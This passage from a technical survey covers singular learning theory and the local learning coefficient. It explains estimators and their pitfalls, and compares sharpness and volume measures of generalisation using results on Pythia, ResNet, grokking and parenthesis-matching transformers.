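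The experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers examined checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

Checkpoints with a higher estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) needed more levels. Over a large part of training the relationship was close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98. The fits leave out some checkpoints. The results for other kinds of compression were less clear:

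| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products | Mostly harder at higher estimated LLC, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less tolerance at higher estimated LLC |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss too irregular for a comparison |

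This is reasonable evidence that the estimate reflects a real property of these models, but it does not test the numbers the formula gives. The estimates were only in the hundreds, so for the largest model the formula would give less than a millionth of a bit per parameter, which is far too little. Urdshals and colleagues themselves consider such low estimates unrealistic. Both quantities also rise during training, so anything else that grows steadily with training time would correlate with them.

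The models became less compressible as they learned. A lower λ is an advantage only among solutions with similar losses, and these checkpoints had different losses.

### Prediction without independent samples

The guarantees so far assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) removes this assumption by adapting a theorem about Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with all computer programs as hypotheses. Solomonoff induction's prior comes from feeding random bits to a universal machine, so a program of K bits has a weight of at least 2^−K. If such a program generates the data, the total prediction loss exceeds that program's own loss by at most K bits, however many examples there are. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

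Bushnaq replaces the programs with a network's parameter settings and puts a uniform prior on a box of them. The learner repeatedly receives an input, predicts a yes-or-no label, sees the answer and updates its posterior. Choose any reference setting w* and any precision ε. Let C be the number of bits needed to locate the function of w* to this precision. That is, 2^−C is the share of the box in which the log₂-probability of every label on every input is within ε of the value at w*. After n labels, measuring loss in bits,

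total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C + nε.

The proof is short:

1. Multiply together the probabilities that the learner gave to the labels that occurred. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the whole box, of the probability that each setting gives to the full sequence of labels.
2. Keep only the settings near w*, which fill a share 2^−C of the box. Leaving out the rest can only lower the average.
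3. Each remaining setting gives every label at least 2^−ε times the probability that w* gives it, and therefore gives the whole sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability.
4. The product is thus at least 2^−C · 2^(−nε) times the probability under w*. Taking minus log₂ gives the bound.

For example, with C = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits higher than that of w*, or 0.011 bits per label.

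The proof never uses the distribution of the inputs, so they can depend on one another or change partway through, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs. Because any possible input might come next, the volume may include only settings that agree with w* on all of them. The learning coefficient requires a small difference only on average over the training distribution. When w* gives the true probabilities, the stricter condition can only reduce the volume and raise the number of bits. This follows from the definitions, although Bushnaq's post contains the opposite guess.

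C can depend heavily on the range of possible inputs. Suppose a one-parameter model gives the label "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). If x can be any real number, even a tiny change in w changes the log-probabilities at some inputs by arbitrarily large amounts, so C is infinite. If x lies between −R and R, C is finite, and doubling R adds about one bit to it.

Bushnaq's learner keeps updating after the inputs change, and all of the 1,100 extra bits could fall on the first labels after the change. The bound therefore does not guarantee good predictions from a network that is frozen after training and then used on new kinds of input. It is also useful only if some w* predicts well on both the old and the new inputs. The bound does not establish whether gradient descent comes close to this Bayesian learner, and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for real networks.

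### Could networks and programs learn alike?

Bushnaq proposes two conjectures comparing learning with networks to learning over programs on a universal computer with limited time and memory. The first is that the program learner predicts as well as any parameter setting w*, apart from the sum of C, the bits needed to describe the architecture, and a small rounding term. The second is that the network learner predicts as well as any program, apart from the sum of the program's length, the bits needed to build the computer inside the network, and the nε term. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing the programming language.

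The first conjecture is plausible because a computer can simulate a network to any chosen precision. The second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq's definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and many such families can't simulate a computer.

The second conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that feed their outputs back in as inputs, since both can simulate a computer. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers but failed. Spare parameters count as free only if they don't disturb the computation whatever values they take, and this was hard to arrange. The attempts gave bounds that multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than one. Even a complete proof would concern Bayesian learning, so it would not show that gradient descent finds short programs.

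### The learning coefficient and the Solomonoff distribution

A more recent theorem resembles the first conjecture but has no limits on time or memory. The Solomonoff distribution M gives each string z the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits, produces output that begins with z. Minus the logarithm of M(z) is then a code length for z. For n independent examples, Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that

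−log M(data) ≤ n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The right-hand side is Watanabe's free energy formula for a chosen statistical model, where w₀ is an optimal parameter setting. The model must be computable and must give every outcome a probability above some fixed positive number. Watanabe's conditions must also hold.

The proof constructs one machine that imitates Bayesian learning for every n at once. A fixed grid of parameter settings would eventually be too coarse, and no machine can draw a real number to infinite precision before it starts. Troiani and Murfet's machine therefore refines its choice as it goes:

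1. It starts with a box that contains all the parameter settings.
2. Before printing the t-th outcome, it uses random bits to move into smaller and smaller sub-boxes, choosing each with its share of the prior. It stops when the log-probability of any outcome varies by at most 1/t² within the box.
3. It prints an outcome drawn from the model at the centre of the current box, then continues with t + 1.

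The total error in the log-probability of a sequence is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64. The machine's probability for every dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. The machine is one of the programs that contribute to M, so M is at least this probability times a constant that depends on the length of the machine's description. Taking the negative logarithm of this bound and applying Watanabe's formula gives the theorem.

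This does not make the learning coefficient λ equal to Kolmogorov complexity. M also includes every other program, and some of them may give much shorter codes. Unlike M, λ depends on the chosen model. For example, with suitably rounded outputs, the models w³·x⁴ and (1 − w³)·x⁴ would both give upper bounds for the same data, despite their different values of λ.

If w₀ is computable, we can even remove the log n term by writing w₀ into a machine that samples from the true distribution directly. If this takes k extra bits of description, the new bound has a larger constant but no λ log n term, so it is lower than the old one once λ log₂ n exceeds k, ignoring other constants. For λ = 5 and k = 200, this happens when n exceeds 2^40, about a trillion examples. The length of a program for the true distribution therefore enters the bound as a constant, while λ measures how fast the number of bits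 needed to locate good parameters grows with the amount of data.

Troiani and Murfet's machine draws its parameters from the prior and never uses the data, so the theorem involves no training to compare with gradient descent.

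## What do estimates of the learning coefficient show in trained networks?

When no exact value is known, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by sampling parameters near the solution and measuring how much the loss rises. The estimates match the exact values well in large linear networks. Nobody can check them this way in deep nonlinear networks, and they depend on the sampler's settings, so they are more useful for comparing similar networks than as absolute numbers.

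### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a solution w* from n training examples in four steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over the parameters near w*: p(w) ∝ exp(−t·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), where t = n/log n.
2. Draw many samples of w from this distribution.
3. Average the training loss L_n(w) over the samples.
4. Subtract the solution's own loss and multiply by t.

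The formula is therefore

λ̂(w*) = (n / log n) · [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)].

The volume law explains why this works. When m = 1, the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by between u and u + du is proportional to u^(λ−1)·du. The sampler gives these settings a weight of exp(−tu). The average of u under the combined weight u^(λ−1)·exp(−tu) is exactly λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, t is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to an estimate of 46.

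An ordinary posterior would have t = n. Using t = n/log n instead gives a "tempered" posterior, which has a higher temperature, so the samples spread over a wider region. At t = n, the rise in total training loss is about as large as the sampling noise in that loss, but at t = n/log n the rise outgrows the noise as n increases. Watanabe proved that with t = n/log n the estimate has no bias in the limit of large n, if the samples come from a suitable bounded region around w*. Lau and colleagues replace the region's boundary with the Gaussian term (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖², and conjecture that the limit stays the same for suitable values of γ.

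To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of Langevin dynamics with finite steps and gradients from small batches. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (η/2) · [−t·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η · z,

where η is the step size, L_batch is the average loss on a random batch of examples, and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient pulls w towards lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards w*, and the noise pushes it around. The results depend on several settings:

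| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The samples don't spread far enough, so the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or overflows |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Only computing time is lost |
| Localisation strength γ | The sampler can drift to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The samples reflect the Gaussian term instead of the loss |
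| Inverse temperature t/n | The samples may leave the region where the volume law holds | Noise in the training data matters more |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of these. To check it, they compute the probability that a related exact algorithm would accept each step, and recommend an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average means the step is too large, although they give the opposite advice here, apparently by mistake.

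No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly near degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the basic algorithm can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow that fast with only two layers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds that the learning coefficient estimate probably has a bias that depends on the step size, and that measuring this bias is an open problem.

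### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks of each size. They reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices at random, so the solutions varied in degeneracy. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact values, both at the parameters that had generated the data and at solutions that gradient descent found.

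Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same idea to compare five sampling algorithms. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradient.

For nonlinear networks the evidence is weaker. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD, which uses small batches, with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using small batches had little effect on the estimates. But both samplers used the same formula and the same Gaussian term, so they could share an error. Furman and Lau say that checking the accuracy of the estimates for nonlinear networks will require new mathematics.

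They also rescaled two layers of a ReLU network in a way that leaves its function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, as it should, while the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling, which would be harder to do for an ordinary trained network.

Estimates of the learning coefficient λ can be too low even in models where its exact value is known. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a curve fitted to estimates for products of two matrices of different ranks. The curve has the predicted shape, but its coefficients are about 13% too small. Lakkapragada also estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 parameters, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, but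 the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range.

Approximate degeneracy is a better explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that a narrow range creates exact degeneracy. A narrow range can't create exact degeneracy, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. But for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x^100 is never larger than 10^−30, so its coefficient can change enormously without noticeably affecting the loss. Above degree 499, the 500 training points also no longer determine the polynomial.

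### Degeneracy at a finite scale

The exact coefficient describes the limit in which the loss tolerance ε goes to zero, but no experiment reaches that limit. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring the coefficient at a chosen tolerance instead:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

This is the slope of log volume plotted against log tolerance. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. For tolerances well above c⁴, the fourth power dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4. Well below c⁴ the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/2. (The paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4), which seems to be a slip.)

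The estimator of Lau and colleagues behaves similarly. For c = 0.1 the exact coefficient is 0.5. If we ignore sampling noise and the Gaussian term, the estimator's formula gives about 0.30 at n = 10,000 and 0.44 at n = 1,000,000. The first figure is lower because 10,000 examples contain too little information to resolve the quadratic term well, so it isn't simply an error. Estimates at different dataset sizes can therefore differ even when the exact coefficient is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to choose ε. One of their suggestions is to base it on how much the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

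### Image classifiers

Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Setting | Values | Change that went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Higher |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Smaller |
| Momentum (how much each step continues earlier ones) | 0 to 0.9 | Higher |

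The LLC estimates differed between these networks even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs. Networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights also had lower estimates.

This correlation doesn't establish that a lower LLC caused the higher accuracy. Lau and colleagues changed the optimiser, which changed both the estimate and the accuracy. The optimiser also affects other properties, such as the curvature of the loss and the size of the weights, and any of these could have caused the higher accuracy. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to change the LLC while keeping the training loss and these other properties the same.

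A theorem by Muta and Imaizumi gives some reason to expect a causal link. It gives an upper bound on the generalisation error of parameters near a global minimum, and this bound is lower when the minimum has a lower LLC. However, a network's error can be far below its bound, so when two networks are compared, the one with the lower bound may still have the higher error.

The short sampling runs are a further problem. Consider a direction in which the loss rises as ½hs², where s is the distance from the solution. The exact coefficient counts every such direction as 1/2, however small the curvature h is. But if the sampler starts at the solution and takes T steps, the direction contributes only about

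½ · [1 − exp(−η·t·T·h)].

For most of the ResNet18 runs, η was 2 × 10⁻⁷ and T was 3,000, so the exponent is about −2.8h. A direction then contributes 0.47 if h = 1 but only 0.12 if h = 0.1. Lower curvature would therefore reduce the estimate even if the exact LLC stayed the same. Lau and colleagues chose their settings in a calibration run, but they warn that a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can hide a large underestimate.

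For the same reason, we should not conclude much from how small the estimates are. In a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on MNIST, the estimates were around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for a regular model of that size. They varied little across 80 training runs, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but not that 1,000 is the true value. Lau and colleagues say that for most practical models the estimates are useful for comparing networks in a shared setting.

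### Networks that have not reached a minimum

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but researchers often want to track it during training. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when a checkpoint is not a minimum, the sampler can find parameters with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) estimates λ from the variance of the sampled losses, which avoids subtracting the checkpoint's loss. Under the weight u^(λ−1)·exp(−tu), u has variance λ/t², so multiplying the variance by t² also gives λ. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 for losses computed on the full dataset.

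With small batches, the variance also includes noise from the choice of examples. Cai measures the loss on several separate batches at each sampled setting, estimates the noise from the differences between batches, and subtracts it. In a one-parameter test with λ = 1/2, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58. The correction removes noise from the measured losses, but not the errors that noisy gradients cause in the sampler's path.

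Cai then followed five networks as they trained on MNIST. The table gives the averages.

| Measurement | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| Test loss | 0.774 | 0.094 | 0.075 |

Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected value fell in all five networks while the corrected value rose, which reverses the conclusion about late training. The test loss improved over the same epochs, so a lower estimate does not always go with better predictions when the training loss is also changing.

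The corrected value may not be an LLC either. On a slope with no curvature, the variance method gives a positive number and the usual method gives its negative. The late rise also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic of training at a particular sampling radius.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. Their behavioural loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of w and those of the original network w*, over the training inputs. It is zero at w*, so every checkpoint is a minimum of its own behavioural loss. It also distinguishes networks that have the same training loss but produce different outputs. They define the effective parameter count as twice the learning coefficient of this loss at a chosen ε.

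The learning coefficient can also be estimated with a loss that compares outputs with the trained network's own outputs instead of the original labels. This measures how many ways the network can change without changing its outputs. But the free energy formula would then apply to learning from those outputs, so it no longer connects the coefficient to test error on the real task. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses a similar comparison of outputs to estimate volumes directly.

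### Grokking

In grokking, a network begins to generalise, sometimes long after it has fitted its training data. Cullen and colleagues, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested the idea that this is a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with similar training loss but a lower LLC. Their task was addition modulo 53, in which the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 53. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, using 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed.

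The sum of the second derivatives of the loss, a standard measure of curvature, followed nearly the same path as the LLC estimate until the end of the transition. It then rose while the LLC estimate continued to fall, so the estimate was not just measuring curvature.

The measured fall supports the explanation better than the paper's formulas do. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the LLC of the memorising solution is at most pK/2 = 27,136. The formula for a typical generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896, about three times as high. The two are hard to compare because the first is for a network with frozen first-layer weights and the second includes both layers. Cullen and colleagues note that a network with fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower LLC. By their formula, the generalising solution would need fewer than about 344 distinct units for its LLC to fall below the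 upper bound for the memorising solution.

Lakkapragada asked whether the theory can also predict how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same task, 168 grokked. The logarithm of their grokking time varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. The same test on the toy model of superposition was inconclusive. These results are not very surprising, because the speed of a transition should depend on the barrier between two solutions, and the test compared only the solutions.

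Lakkapragada also found a memorising network with a lower estimated LLC than a generalising network with a different architecture. A lower LLC is therefore not enough to identify the generalising network when architectures differ. The result doesn't contradict the explanation of grokking, which compares solutions within one network.

### Steering the choice between two solutions

The most direct test so far changes the training data to change the LLC. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. They left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules then fit the training data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks that the numbers are equal. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because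 only the counting rule accepts them.

To shift the posterior from one rule to the other, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affect the LLCs of the two solutions differently. They estimated each string's effect from how its loss varied with the total loss during sampling. They then generated more strings of two kinds and retrained 100 networks on each dataset. Both rules reject all the added strings, so these strings provide no evidence about which rule is correct.

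| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. As planned, they raised the estimated LLC of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. All 100 retrained networks learned to count.

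The "almost equal" strings lowered the LLC of both the counting and the nesting solutions, although they were supposed to raise it for the counting solutions. The LLC of the nesting solutions fell by more, so the difference between the two still moved in the intended direction, and more networks learned the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for their method, which assumes small ones.

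This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the ResNet18 correlation, because Wang and Murfet used the LLC to choose an intervention and correctly predicted the direction of its effect. It is still not conclusive. The added strings change the gradients throughout training, so they could make one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its LLC. The prediction also assumes that gradient descent finds solutions with high posterior probability, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

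## Do flatter and larger low-loss regions generalise better?

The learning coefficient describes how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Older research measures, at a fixed scale, how steeply the loss rises around a solution or how much parameter space the region fills. Both properties can predict test error among networks trained on the same data, but the predictions depend on the measure used and often fail when the training method or the amount of data changes.

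### Flat minima and batch size

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalise better at flat minima, which are wide, connected regions of parameter space where the error is nearly constant. Their argument was based on description length. At a flat minimum, we can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much, so we need fewer bits to describe the network.

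In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues revived the idea that flatter regions generalise better to explain why training with large batches often gives worse test accuracy. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let each weight *w* change by up to 0.001 × (1 + |*w*|) and searched for the highest loss within those limits. The sharpness is the rise in loss divided by one plus the original loss, as a percentage.

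| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech data | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
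| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate in every case, but the size of the increase in sharpness did not predict how much accuracy fell. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3 points. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, also cites later work that traced the accuracy gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates, and eliminated the gap by adjusting the number of updates.

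### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can make a solution as sharp as we like without changing its function. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x).

With u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, it computes |x|. Suppose |x| is also the target, the inputs are symmetric about zero with an average square of 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Near the solution the loss is

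L = ¼(u₁v₁ − 1)² + ¼(|u₂|v₂ − 1)².

The largest curvature at this solution is ½(u₁² + v₁²) = 1. If we multiply both first-layer weights by 10 and divide both second-layer weights by 10, the network still computes |x|, but the largest curvature rises to about 50. Using a factor of 100 instead raises it to about 5,000.

Keskar and colleagues' measure has the same problem. If we shrink the first-layer weights to 0.001 and raise the second-layer weights to 1,000, changing each first-layer weight by 0.001 is enough to make the network output zero everywhere.

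Plain volume fails for a different reason, which is that it can be infinite. Some small box around the solution contains only low-loss settings. Doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer ones moves this box elsewhere without changing its volume, because the box doubles in width along two parameters and halves along two. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all inside one connected low-loss region. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume in this sense, provided neither weight matrix is zero.

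The table shows which measures avoid the problem for the network that computes |x|.

| Measure | Original weights | Rescaled by 10 | Rescaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Largest curvature, with changes measured relative to each weight's size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local learning coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume of the whole low-loss region under a fixed prior | V | V | V |

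The learning coefficient stays the same because no smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can alter it, as Lau and colleagues proved. The relative measure in the second row is a form of adaptive sharpness. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives another measure unaffected by rescaling whole layers or single units. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that curvature becomes invariant if the metric, which defines distances between parameter settings, changes along with the coordinates.

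A prior makes the total volume finite, and all three versions of the network lie in the same region, so they share its volume V. But V depends on the prior. For a single unit v·ReLU(ux) with independent normal weights of standard deviation 1, the weights that give a slope near 1 have about 12 times the volume of those that give a slope near 3. With a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is about 2.5.

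### Sharpness and test error in large comparisons

An invariant measure still has to predict test error. In a 2019 study of over 10,000 models, Yiding Jiang and colleagues found that some sharpness measures correlated well with generalisation on small image datasets. Other researchers later objected that the study's evaluation method could hide cases where these measures fail.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower. In the table, CLIP is a model trained on captioned images, and BERT is an early language model.

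| Networks | Relationship between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Does not identify the best models; flatter ones did worse on altered kinds of image |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation; 0.30 and −0.36 overall |
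| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive correlation, even with the same augmentation |

Sharpness mostly varied with the learning rate. High learning rates led to flatter solutions, which can help when training from scratch. During CLIP fine-tuning, however, high learning rates also disturb the features the model has already learned, which lowers accuracy on altered images.

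A simple linear model shows why no single sharpness measure can work for every task. The model's output is the sum of u_i·v_i·x_i, so its effective coefficients are β_i = u_i·v_i. With suitable scaling, average sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |β_i|, while worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |β_i|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are flatter than (½, ½, ½, ½) on average but sharper in the worst case. The average measure predicts generalisation better if the true function uses few inputs, and the worst-case measure does if it uses many.

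*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies generalisation in some settings with two-layer ReLU networks. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet algorithms that minimise sharpness can still find solutions that generalise well, so something other than flatness must lead them to these solutions.

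Two recent studies give more support to the idea that flatter regions generalise better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a new measure of sharpness and the gap between training and test loss. But the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the plots use the value that gives the highest correlation, so the result looks better than it would if the parameter had been fixed in advance.

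Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between training and test loss. This would happen in about half the pairs if the measures were unrelated to the gap. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the complexity measure, it happened in 49.5% of pairs when they used curvature to measure sharpness. It happened in 3.4% when they instead used the rise in loss after adding random noise of about half each weight's size.

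This suggests that curvature at a single point is a poor guide to how the loss behaves in the surrounding region. For example, if the loss rises as w⁴ along a direction, its curvature in that direction is zero at w = 0, but a large enough step still raises the loss.

The most reliable complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs, but this may be partly because the comparison used test loss instead of test accuracy. Larger outputs make wrong predictions more confident, which raises the test loss even if the number of errors stays the same. No combination worked well for a WideResNet (a convolutional network with wide layers) without batch normalisation, where at least 27.7% of the pairs were wrong.

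### Estimating volume directly

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated volumes instead of curvatures. For a network with n parameters, their method has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction and move away from the solution until the loss reaches 0.1. Call the distance r.
2. Repeat this for 3,000 directions.
3. Average rⁿ over the directions and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

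This measures only the star-shaped part of the low-loss region, meaning the points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the region.

To find solutions that generalise badly, Huang and colleagues "poisoned" the training by rewarding the network for mislabelling a set of extra examples. On photographs of house numbers, a normal network reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both fitted the training set perfectly. The low-loss regions around the good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around the bad ones. In high dimensions, a small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. With 270,000 parameters, a 9% larger radius is enough.

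The average of rⁿ is correct in principle, but nearly every sample is far too small. Consider an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of its axes and radius 10 along the other half. Its volume is 10^(n/2) times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit r to about 1.4. With a million parameters, a typical sample of rⁿ is therefore about 10^148,000, while the true average is 10^500,000. The directions with large enough r to correct the estimate are so rare that we would never draw one.

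In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose found the same shortfall in real networks, often by millions of orders of magnitude. They made three changes to the method:

- They stretch the random directions towards the flatter parameters, then divide by a factor that keeps the estimate correct on average. For the ellipsoid, the ideal stretch would turn it into a ball, and one sample would give the exact volume. In large networks they choose the stretch from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores.
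- They measure volume under the normal distribution used to initialise the weights. This keeps the volume finite when some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank.
- They define the region by behaviour. A setting counts if its output probabilities stay within an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from those of the trained network.

The estimate is still effectively a lower bound, because the probability that it is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). The stretch that gives the largest estimate is therefore the most accurate. Nobody knows how far the best estimates are from the true volumes.

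### The volume of a trained language model

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialisation has about a 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) chance of landing in the trained model's region. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store each parameter. The estimated probability may be much too low, or training may have moved many weights to values that are very unlikely at initialisation.

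The volume fell quickly early in training, then more slowly. We would expect this if the network is learning more, since a more specific function takes more bits to locate.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared normal and poisoned versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, while it was learning less than the normal one. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below that of the normal network. The difference was also visible on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically. This supports a link between overfitting and small volume, but only for networks deliberately trained to fail.

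The estimated volume was roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power n/2, as in a regular model, but estimates of the local learning coefficient are far lower than n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their behavioural measure or the normal prior explains the difference, but the estimation method could also produce it. Along almost any random line, the divergence rises quadratically, so the distance r at which it reaches the tolerance is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, and rⁿ to its (n/2)th power. This holds even if half of the parameters have no effect, so the power n/2 is not good evidence that these networks are regular.

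### More data leads to smaller regions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied how volume changes with the amount of training data. They trained networks on between 0.1% and 100% of a dataset and measured the volume of the region around each solution where the loss on a chosen subset was below 0.1. They used Huang and colleagues' method with 500 directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer.

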